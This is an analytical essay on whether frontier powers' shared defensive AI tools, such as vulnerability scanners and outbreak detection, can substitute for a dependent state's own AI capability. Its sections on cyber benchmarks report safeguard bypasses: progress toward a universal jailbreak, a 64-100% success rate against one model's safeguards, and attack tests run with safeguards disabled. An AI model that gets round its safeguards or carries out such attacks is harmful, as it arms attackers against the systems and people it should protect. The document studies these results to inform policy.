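# Can shared AI defenses replace a state's own AI capability in national security?

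## What shared AI defenses are and what they are offered in exchange for

Shared AI defenses are defensive AI tools, or the results of running them, that one state or its companies supply to another. Some look for flaws in software before attackers find them. Others could watch health data for the first signs of an outbreak. Few states can supply these defenses. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and in 2026 the companies that build them are in the United States and China, the two frontier powers. Almost every other country is a dependent state, meaning that it gets its most capable AI from a frontier power. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divided countries in much the same way, though they noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to reach the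 frontier.

The defense ministry of a dependent state has to decide whether to accept a frontier power's tools or build its own. Accepting is faster and costs less. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that by 2030 the largest training runs could require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and as much electricity as a city of a million people uses. But a ministry that accepts depends on a provider (the frontier power and the companies under its law) for part of the country's defense. The offer may also require the state not to develop frontier AI itself, in which case the ministry has to judge whether the tools could replace the capability it would give up.

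### Why the same model defends and attacks

Some software mistakes let an outsider make a program crash, leak data or hand over control of the machine. To find one, a researcher reads the code, works out how it handles unexpected input, and confirms the flaw by building an input that triggers it. Defenders do this work so they can write a patch, which is a correction to the code, but the same work also produces much of an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. Because defense and attack share most of this work, a model that is good at one is good at the other, even if nobody trained it for attack. The US company Anthropic attributes the hacking skill of its model Claude Mythos Preview to general strength in coding and reasoning.

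Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that introduced Mythos Preview on April 7, gives three examples of what the model found. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. It also chained together several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The maintainers have patched all of these flaws, which attackers could have exploited if they had found them first.

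Anthropic therefore did not put Mythos Preview on general sale and instead shared it with selected organizations through Project Glasswing. Eleven outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation, got the model for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. An initial update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated May 22, reported that the project had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, so many that checking and patching them had become the slowest step. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organizations based in more than 15 countries.

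This was the first large case of selective sharing, and access was not offered in exchange for restraint. Anthropic's stated condition was that an organization meet its security requirements, which required no promise from the organization's government. Anthropic also thought the group with access was far too small. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would need the most advanced cyber tools, and it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

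On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its next model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Anyone could use Fable 5, but a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied instead when filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model by harvesting its answers. According to Anthropic, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Both models went offline for all users after a White House directive of June 12, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described.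 They have since come back online.

By December 2026 the arrangement resembled a licensing system. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and handling incidents. Red Team Access adds authorized attacks to test systems, and government teams may apply for it. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfer systems, and it allows at most 25 users per organization. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier together with the US government, so a foreign cyber agency that wants the fullest access must satisfy both.

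In biosecurity, the obvious tool to share is outbreak detection. Dennis and colleagues mention AI systems that process public health data to detect the spread of dangerous pathogens. A provider could run such a system on data from many countries and send each one its alerts, or let a health ministry query it directly. This looks easier to share than a tool that finds software flaws, because information about an unusual cluster of pneumonia cases doesn't help anyone make a virus.

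Other biological skills can help or harm, as the cyber ones can. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell, a useful step in designing gene therapies. The Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models without being trained for the task. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, and at launch it diverted most biology questions away from Fable 5.

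### Forms of supply and levels of own capability

A provider can supply a defense in three forms, and they leave the recipient with very different things in hand.

A provider can share findings and fixes, such as flaw reports, patches and outbreak alerts, without giving the recipient access to the model. Any country that installs the OpenBSD patch receives a defense this way, even if it doesn't know about Mythos. Anthropic's program also has a commercial version, the managed service, in which a security firm's staff run the model and the customer gets only the finished work.

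The provider can offer a hosted service, a model that runs on the provider's computers and that the recipient uses over a network. The recipient chooses what to scan and when, but the provider can monitor, limit or end that use.

Or it can hand over the model's weights (its trained parameters), which let the recipient run the model at home if it has enough hardware. When a developer publishes the weights for everyone, the model is called open-weight, and a state can obtain it without any agreement.

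On the recipient's side, own capability means AI capability that the state controls itself. It has five levels.

| Level | What the state can do itself | What it still needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Using | Put a foreign model to work on its own systems and act on the results | The model and the computers it runs on |
| Testing | Measure what a model can do and what it misses | The model, with deep enough access to test it |
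| Hosting | Run a model on computers it controls | The weights, and usually the chips |
| Adapting | Retrain a hosted model on its own data and for its own systems | A good model to start from |
| Training | Build a model of its own from the beginning | Usually the chips |

Each level costs much more than the one before, and a state can stop at any of them. A state can learn something important about a model by testing it, even if it did not build it. For example, in a short trial of Fable 5, the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's own bug bounty had failed to produce one in over 1,000 hours.

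The levels matter most when a state loses access. Its fallback is what it can still do at that point. A state that only uses a hosted service is left with its staff and the patches they have already installed, while a state that hosts a model itself still has that model, though it will become outdated.

### Restraint in return for benefits

The idea of offering technology in exchange for restraint comes from nuclear arms control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return they could expect help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shares technical knowledge and carries out inspections. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts roughly 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons and nine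 that have. The treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which armed themselves without signing, or North Korea, which signed, left and then armed, according to the notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Stafford and Trager built a mathematical model to examine whether rivals in AI could strike a similar deal. Two states do research over many rounds. Progress comes partly by chance, so neither knows when the race will end. Each advance benefits the state that makes it but may also cause accidents that hurt both. The first state to reach a threshold, "transformative AI", wins a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. In any round, the leader may share some of what it knows. Under certain conditions, the two settle into a pact in which the laggard gives up one line of research and the leader keeps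 sharing other discoveries.

The leader keeps supplying shared defenses because the laggard could otherwise re-enter the race. Regular payments of money would not preserve that threat. Once the leader was far enough ahead, the laggard could no longer race effectively, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would refuse the deal at the start. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge works better because it keeps the laggard advancing, so the laggard remains able to race if the leader stops sharing. Where small advances are valuable and being first matters a great deal, the pact is possible only if the laggard starts fairly close behind.

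This is discouraging for most dependent states, because a country with no frontier developer has no race to resume. Defensive tools are also a poor substitute for the shared research in the model, because a patch or a hosted scanner teaches the recipient very little about building AI. A state could receive excellent tools for ten years and end up with less leverage over its provider than it started with.

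Trading defensive AI for restraint also differs from the nuclear case in what states receive. Under the NPT, states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for help with nuclear electricity. For protection, they often relied on a separate security guarantee, a promise by one state to protect another, though such promises have long been doubted. A state that accepts defensive AI in exchange for restraint receives protection as part of the trade, so it loses part of its defense if the other side stops providing it.

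Few proposals include defensive tools, but the report by Dennis and colleagues does. It covers benefit sharing broadly, from cheap computing power to a share of AI profits, and suggests making some benefits conditional on joining international safety agreements. Frontier powers might, for instance, promise other states money and useful technologies in exchange for staying out of a risky race. But the report discusses defensive cyber tools and outbreak detection separately, under collective security, because attacks and epidemics cross borders and a provider protects itself by sharing. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the US sharing satellite-tracking data, even with China, to prevent collisions in orbit. They also warn that a provider could break its commitments and leave recipients more vulnerable than before, and that a ban on developing competing models could keep a recipient from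 ever becoming self-sufficient.

Most other proposals offer general benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to groups that the market serves badly. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues are also concerned with the billions of people who may miss out on AI's gains. To induce states to regulate frontier AI, Belfield would let them import the most advanced chips only if their regulation passes international inspection. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, would slow AI development for about a decade and distribute the benefits.

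The treaty drafts specify what states would give up more precisely than what they would get in return. They usually define the limits by training compute, the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed thresholds for regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it above 10^22. It suggests offering other states "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" to join, with sanctions as a fallback. The "security" on offer could include defensive tools.

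Unlike the NPT, the plan from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would bind the United States and China as well, so a state that signed would not be giving up something its protector kept. The plan also covers lower levels of a state's own capability than training frontier models. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, hardware worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). That would put much of a state's hosting and adapting of models under foreign monitoring too.

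An explicit trade, in which the leader in AI provides defensive tools and the other side halts frontier development, appears mainly in online essays about US strategy. No government has yet published terms for one.

### What a substitute would have to do

Whether tools can replace a capability depends on what the capability is for. In national security, a state with strong AI of its own can use it to:

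- find and fix weaknesses in its own systems;
- detect attacks under way;
- respond, by containing the damage and restoring service;
- attribute an attack, that is, establish who was behind it with enough confidence to act;
- retaliate, or be visibly able to;
- judge threats, by keeping a threat model, a working list of who might attack, by what means and against what, which decides what a defense looks for;
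- bargain with other states, including over the terms of supply.

Anthropic's current tiers cover the first items on this list well. They allow vulnerability work, building detection systems, incident response, and malware analysis, which helps with attribution. Even the highest tier bars denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage, so a state could not use it to retaliate in those ways. A user license cannot give a state the ability to judge threats or bargain, though a good model may help with the analysis.

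A substitute also has to work in a crisis, when a state needs it most and a provider has the most reasons to hesitate. The provider's government or a company may end or suspend access (withdrawal). If computing capacity is short, the provider may serve itself first (rationing). A tool may also trail the best existing model by some length of time (lag).

The test case is an invented country, Carvia, which has a competent cyber agency that can use and test foreign models but no company able to train a frontier model. Its hostile neighbor has its own frontier AI. A friendly frontier power offers Carvia a hosted service that finds flaws in software and writes patches, with a lag of three months, on condition that Carvia not develop frontier AI. In a quiet year, the offer would very likely leave Carvia safer than its agency could make it alone. How much a short lag would harm Carvia in a bad year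 is harder to tell, but models can improve a good deal from one version to the next. On a test of cyber operations reported on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Mythos 5.1 scores 61.7% and its successor, Mythos 5.2, scores 76.3%.

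## How defenses made by one state can protect another

Other countries also depend on most of the software that Carvia uses. Its ministries run Linux servers, its banks encrypt traffic with OpenSSL, and its hospitals use the same databases as hospitals abroad. The case for relying on foreign tools starts with this shared software, because once someone finds a flaw in it, no other country has to find that flaw again.

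When someone finds a flaw in a piece of software, they report it privately to its maintainers, who release a fix. The fix works for every user who installs it, no matter who found the flaw or which model they used. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic, an attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine and set up a convincing copy of a bank's site. A Carvian bank gets the full benefit of the fix by installing the corrected version.

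Economists would call such a fix a public good, since one user's protection takes nothing away from another's and the fix is hard to withhold from a single country. To keep an OpenSSL patch from Carvia, a provider would have to keep it from its own banks as well. (A commercial vendor can refuse updates to customers in a particular country.) So a state can receive a good deal of protection without any promise from the provider, because the provider uses the same software.

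### Software that only one state uses

Defenses made by one state don't protect code that only another state runs, such as a military command system or a national population register. Foreign companies have no reason to look for flaws in such code and usually aren't allowed to. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorization.

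Software used mainly in one country can be dangerous, as Ukraine learned in 2017. Russian military intelligence inserted malicious code into updates of M.E.Doc, a tax program that a large share of Ukrainian companies used and few foreigners had heard of. The resulting attack, NotPetya, wiped computers across Ukraine and then spread to companies around the world.

Carvia could scan its own register with the hosted service, but it would have to send sensitive code to computers in another country. Its own programmers would also have to make the repairs, though that can be an advantage. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They worked faster than volunteers were patching open-source code, largely because they were fixing their own software.

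National systems also rely on shared software. A population register may be unique to Carvia, but it probably runs on Linux and a common database. Anthropic's public dashboard of reported flaws includes entries for the database PostgreSQL and for DHIS2, a health information system from the University of Oslo that health ministries in dozens of countries use. Shared fixes can therefore protect much of the software a national system is built on, but not the code written specifically for that system.

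### What Project Glasswing found and how much of it got fixed

Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code added 5,500 by October. Reviewers have so far rated more than 33,000 of the combined total high or critical. Anthropic based the numbers on a survey of only some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

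It is much harder to find out how many of those flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products quietly, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the work. A few partners have given figures. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, and that the network company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious.

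For open-source software, Anthropic publishes a count for each stage. These are the figures for November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models produced a candidate flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

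Of the reported findings, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check, so some may be false alarms. Even so, fewer than one in eight reported flaws had a fix, and a released fix may not be widely installed. Anthropic has yet to report many other confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. A dependent state might reasonably worry about this backlog, since a foreign company knows about weaknesses in software the state runs and the state does not.

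The harshest reading of these figures comes from the security vendor VulnCheck, whose *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 new ones since early September, a period in which Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings. According to Cornelißen, the 217 are findings with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. The higher number is the better measure of protection, though it is still small.

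VulnCheck also seems to misread some 1,650 findings marked as duplicates, which it emphasizes as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings.

The criticisms that AI scanners report false vulnerabilities and exaggerate severity are better supported. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used on a huge range of devices, published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. By VulnCheck's count, they rejected 19 as false, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Checking false or inflated reports takes hours that volunteers could have spent on real flaws.

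VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. This could be because the flaws were of little use to attackers or because defenders fixed them in time.

For Carvia, the slow pace of checking and fixing flaws matters more than how many are found. A provider could double the scans it shares and leave Carvia hardly any safer unless someone also pays maintainers or writes better patches. AI can help write patches, but The Hacker News cites work by the security firms 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

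### Proofs of security for shared software

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of software errors, while a scan may miss some. Such proofs used to take too much work for ordinary software. Proving the core of a single operating system, seL4, took experts 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, or code that other programs reuse.

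The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's program for testing open-source code this way, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A fuzz test can try only some inputs. The project automatically converted each test into a formal statement that the program will not crash on any input up to a set size, and Claude then wrote a proof for software called Rocq to check. A compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

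The guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modeled environment of Linux on RISC-V, a chip design that few servers use. A library can also pass and still do something insecure without crashing, such as accepting a forged password.

Still, proofs suit a dependent state unusually well. Carvia would not have to trust Claude, Anthropic, or the frontier power, because its own engineers could run the checker on the proof. No one could later take away the proof or an installed fix. Both become outdated as software changes, though, because new code brings new mistakes and needs new proofs.

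### Foreign help to Ukraine in 2022

Fixes and proofs are useful mainly before an attack. The main example of foreign help to a country already under attack is Ukraine in 2022, before today's AI models existed. About an hour before the invasion on February 24, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the US company Viasat and used by Ukraine's military. Other Russian programs were wiping the disks of Ukrainian government computers.

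The US military and several foreign companies helped Ukraine defend itself. In December 2021, US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, sent a team to hunt for intruders in Ukrainian networks alongside local staff. Hours before the invasion, Microsoft spotted a new disk-wiping program and warned the government. Within three hours, it added detection for the program to its antivirus software, which protected other customers as well. Microsoft and Amazon helped move government data to computers abroad, which Ukrainian law had forbidden until a week before the invasion. An early Russian missile strike hit a government data center. SpaceX sent satellite internet terminals. In April 2022, the Slovak company ESET helped Ukraine's cyber response team stop an attack designed to cut power at electrical substations.

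Ukraine's government kept working, its data survived, and the April attack did not cause the large blackout the attackers wanted. But foreign help didn't protect the Viasat modems, and in December 2023, after almost two years of assistance, hackers knocked out Kyivstar, a phone company with about 24 million mobile customers.

Analysts disagree about how much of Ukraine's success to credit to outside help. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) gave much of the credit to better threat intelligence and to security software on individual computers, but Microsoft was judging its own products. Jon Bateman's *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022), written for the Carnegie Endowment, agreed that the defense was exceptional but gave at least as much weight to Russian failings. Russia had too few skilled hackers for a war of that size, and its armed forces were bad at using what the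 hackers achieved. Ukraine also had years of practice, since Russian hackers had caused blackouts there in 2015 and 2016.

The separate effect of the foreign help will probably stay uncertain, because we can't observe how the war would have gone without it. The most defensible conclusion is that outside tools helped a capable defender a lot. Ukrainian staff knew their own networks and could act on a warning within hours, and the law let the government move its data abroad just in time. A state that accepted the same tools but let its own cyber agency decline would be in a much weaker position than Ukraine was.

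### What attackers learn from a fix

A fix also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the program's old and new versions, see which lines changed, and work backwards. Anyone who hasn't installed the update may then be in more danger than before its release, because many more people know where to look. Anthropic warned in May that models like Mythos make the period between an update's release and its installation riskier by cutting the time and cost of turning a flaw into a working attack.

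The WannaCry attack of 2017 showed the danger of being slow to update. In March Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had built to exploit the flaw, so attackers did not have to work backwards from the fix. In May hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It spread through machines that lacked the March update, reaching more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

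The fix protected the computers that had it, in every country, but each user had to install it, and after two months many had not. If Carvia has a thousand municipal websites that nobody has updated since 2023, the release of a fix could leave it worse off than if the flaw had stayed unknown, especially if a neighbor has its own frontier models and can use them to study the fix the same day to find the flaw.

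### Whether to import the best model or build a weaker one

Some analysts want states to import the strongest model they can get, mainly because attackers move quickly. The United States Studies Centre, a research center in Sydney, argues that performance matters most in national security uses such as finding malware, and that getting the best models with the least delay strengthens defense and deterrence. It notes that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have each invested billions in domestic AI without producing a model that matches the leading American or Chinese ones. A state that builds its own model would therefore pay for training and probably still defend itself with a worse model than it could import.

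In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht expects attackers to have near-leading AI through stolen models, tricks that defeat safeguards, or open-weight models. If attack and defense are finely balanced, a modest difference in quality could decide many contests, so a country with weaker AI than its adversaries would be less secure. He also worries that a government that has paid for a national model may push its agencies to use it, and may put off looking for something better because the project keeps reporting progress.

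The strength of this argument depends on how much better the best model is than the others. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is simply not true that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, a cheaper model would give Carvia most of the benefit. Some of the evidence goes against him. Anthropic reported that Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times what it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, although Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. Anthropic says that generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, but not the most sophisticated ones. So the best model probably matters less for fixing routine flaws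 than for defending against a skilled attacker, which is the situation Carvia fears.

A state that imports a model may also get a restricted version. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cyber work. In a test reported by The Hacker News, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all 50 cyber tasks for ordinary users and 46 for users with Defense Access. For users with Red Team Access, it refused none and completed 34. A Carvian agency comparing this model with a national one would have to base the comparison on the version it was allowed to use.

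The larger objection is that the argument assumes continued access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the foreign service would stop 90 of every 100 serious attacks on Carvia and a national model would stop 70. If Carvia had no protection while the service was off, importing would be the better choice as long as the service was on for more than about 78% of the attacks. A service that is on for 99% of the year could still fall below that threshold, because attacks cluster in crises, when a provider is also most likely to withhold the service.

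Both sources address the risk of relying on foreign AI. The United States Studies Centre, writing just after the US government blocked and then restored foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, warns that access could be abruptly revoked again. It recommends that Australia negotiate priority access for trusted allies, though this would still leave Australia relying on an American promise. Leicht distinguishes the dangers of higher prices, reduced supply and a complete cutoff. Although he strongly supports importing AI, he recommends buying from several suppliers, running the most sensitive uses in secure domestic data centers, and keeping a weaker developer such as the French company Mistral in business as a joint fallback for European allies.

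Leicht also observes that nobody can stockpile AI capability, but Carvia can stockpile some of what the capability produces. If the service ended, Carvia would keep every patch it had installed and every proof it had checked, so it has good reason to use the service heavily in years without a crisis. It would still need someone to find the flaws in software released afterward.

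## How a lag behind the frontier turns into exposure

The service offered to Carvia is three months behind the best model. Suppose Carvia uses it to scan all its software and fixes every flaw it finds. An attacker with the same tool would find little left to exploit, but one with a better tool could find the flaws that Carvia's tool missed. Those flaws are Carvia's exposure, which therefore depends on how far its tool lags behind the attacker's. A tool six months behind the frontier can still be good enough against a gang whose model is a year behind.

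### Putting a number on the attacker's advantage

Suppose that the cyber capability of the best models doubles every T months. A tool that is d months behind the frontier then has 2^(−d/T) times the frontier's capability, which is half of it when d equals T. An attacker's model that is a months behind has 2^(−a/T) times. Dividing the attacker's capability by the defender's gives the attacker's relative advantage:

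2^((d − a)/T)

Above 1, the attacker has the stronger tool. Below 1, the defender does.

One estimate of T comes from figures that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026 and that *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarizes. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. A sixfold increase in 18 months is about 2.6 doublings, so T is about 7 months.

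A newer estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a faster growth rate. It is based on a model's time horizon, which is the length of job the model can reliably do alone, measured by how long the job takes a human expert. For cyber operations, the time horizon doubles roughly every five months, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*. The table gives the attacker's advantage at both rates.

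| Carvia's tool | Attacker's model | Advantage if T = 7 | Advantage if T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months behind | At the frontier | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| 12 months behind | At the frontier | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 months behind | 7 months behind | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 12 months behind | 7 months behind | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The five-month rate is probably the better guide, because a count of attack steps stops growing once a model reaches the last one. AISI's simulation "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. That average can't double again, however much models improve.

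A time horizon also makes the ratio easier to interpret. If Carvia's tool can reliably finish a ten-hour job, an attacker with the frontier model can finish one that takes about fifteen hours. The number of successful attacks depends on how many of Carvia's remaining flaws take between ten and fifteen hours to find and exploit, which nobody knows in advance, so a ratio of 1.5 does not imply 1.5 times as many successful attacks.

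### How far behind the likely attackers are

Carvia's neighbor has its own frontier AI, but the two frontier powers are not level. Epoch AI has put American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, an estimate that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses to model a treaty. If Carvia's provider were American and its neighbor had only the best Chinese models, the three-month tool would be stronger than the neighbor's models. If Carvia's provider were China and an attacker had the best American models, Carvia would be seven months behind even if China held nothing back, and the attacker's advantage would be between 2 and 2.6.

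Criminals are further behind the frontier, but they have good reason to use open-weight models, which they can run without a provider watching. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that this makes them more important to criminals than frontier models. Saxe expects criminals to use GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June 2026, to manage teams of hacking agents that do most of the work of a break-in.

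The most detailed public test of an open-weight model's attack skills came a month later, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model a few days before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

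ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The most serious attack lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never built one, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

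The other test, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours and begins with the attacker already inside a company network of roughly 20 machines. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

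The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack. The testers had also switched off system-level safeguards on the American models, which ordinary users can't do. The comparison therefore better reflects what a government with privileged access could use than what a criminal with a subscription could.

Within a month Z.ai had a stronger model, GLM-5.3. The company reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). Japan's AI safety institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result the firm had seen from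 an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026), though it still trailed the leading models.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in making open release look dangerous, but the ExploitBench scores support the comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives Mythos Preview 57.2%, less than three points above Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3. If the two scores are comparable, criminals could download a model roughly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits less than five months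 after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Broader measures put the gap at four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found this range by comparing the release dates of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of equally skilled closed models. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3. On general capability, Epoch AI finds an average gap of only four months since January 2026.

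So Carvia's three-month tool would be ahead of criminals using the best open models, but possibly by only a month. At a gap of four months, the attacker's advantage is about 0.9, close to parity.

### Where a single number misleads

The formula works only if capability is one quantity that grows smoothly, but capability grows unevenly across tasks. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57% to 41%, but GPT-5.5 led by 71% to 66% on a set of hacking puzzles. Every model scored close to full marks on one set of competition mathematics problems, with GLM-5.2 at 98% and Mythos Preview at 95%. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short, separate tasks and nearly seven months behind on long attacks. A lag can be a serious handicap on one task but make no difference on another that every recent model does well.

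Capability also rises in jumps, when a company releases a new model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that OpenAI model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the hardest category. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported an even sharper jump. Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no attack route planted by its designers. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but both Astra models, with their safeguards disabled, did so in every completed run.

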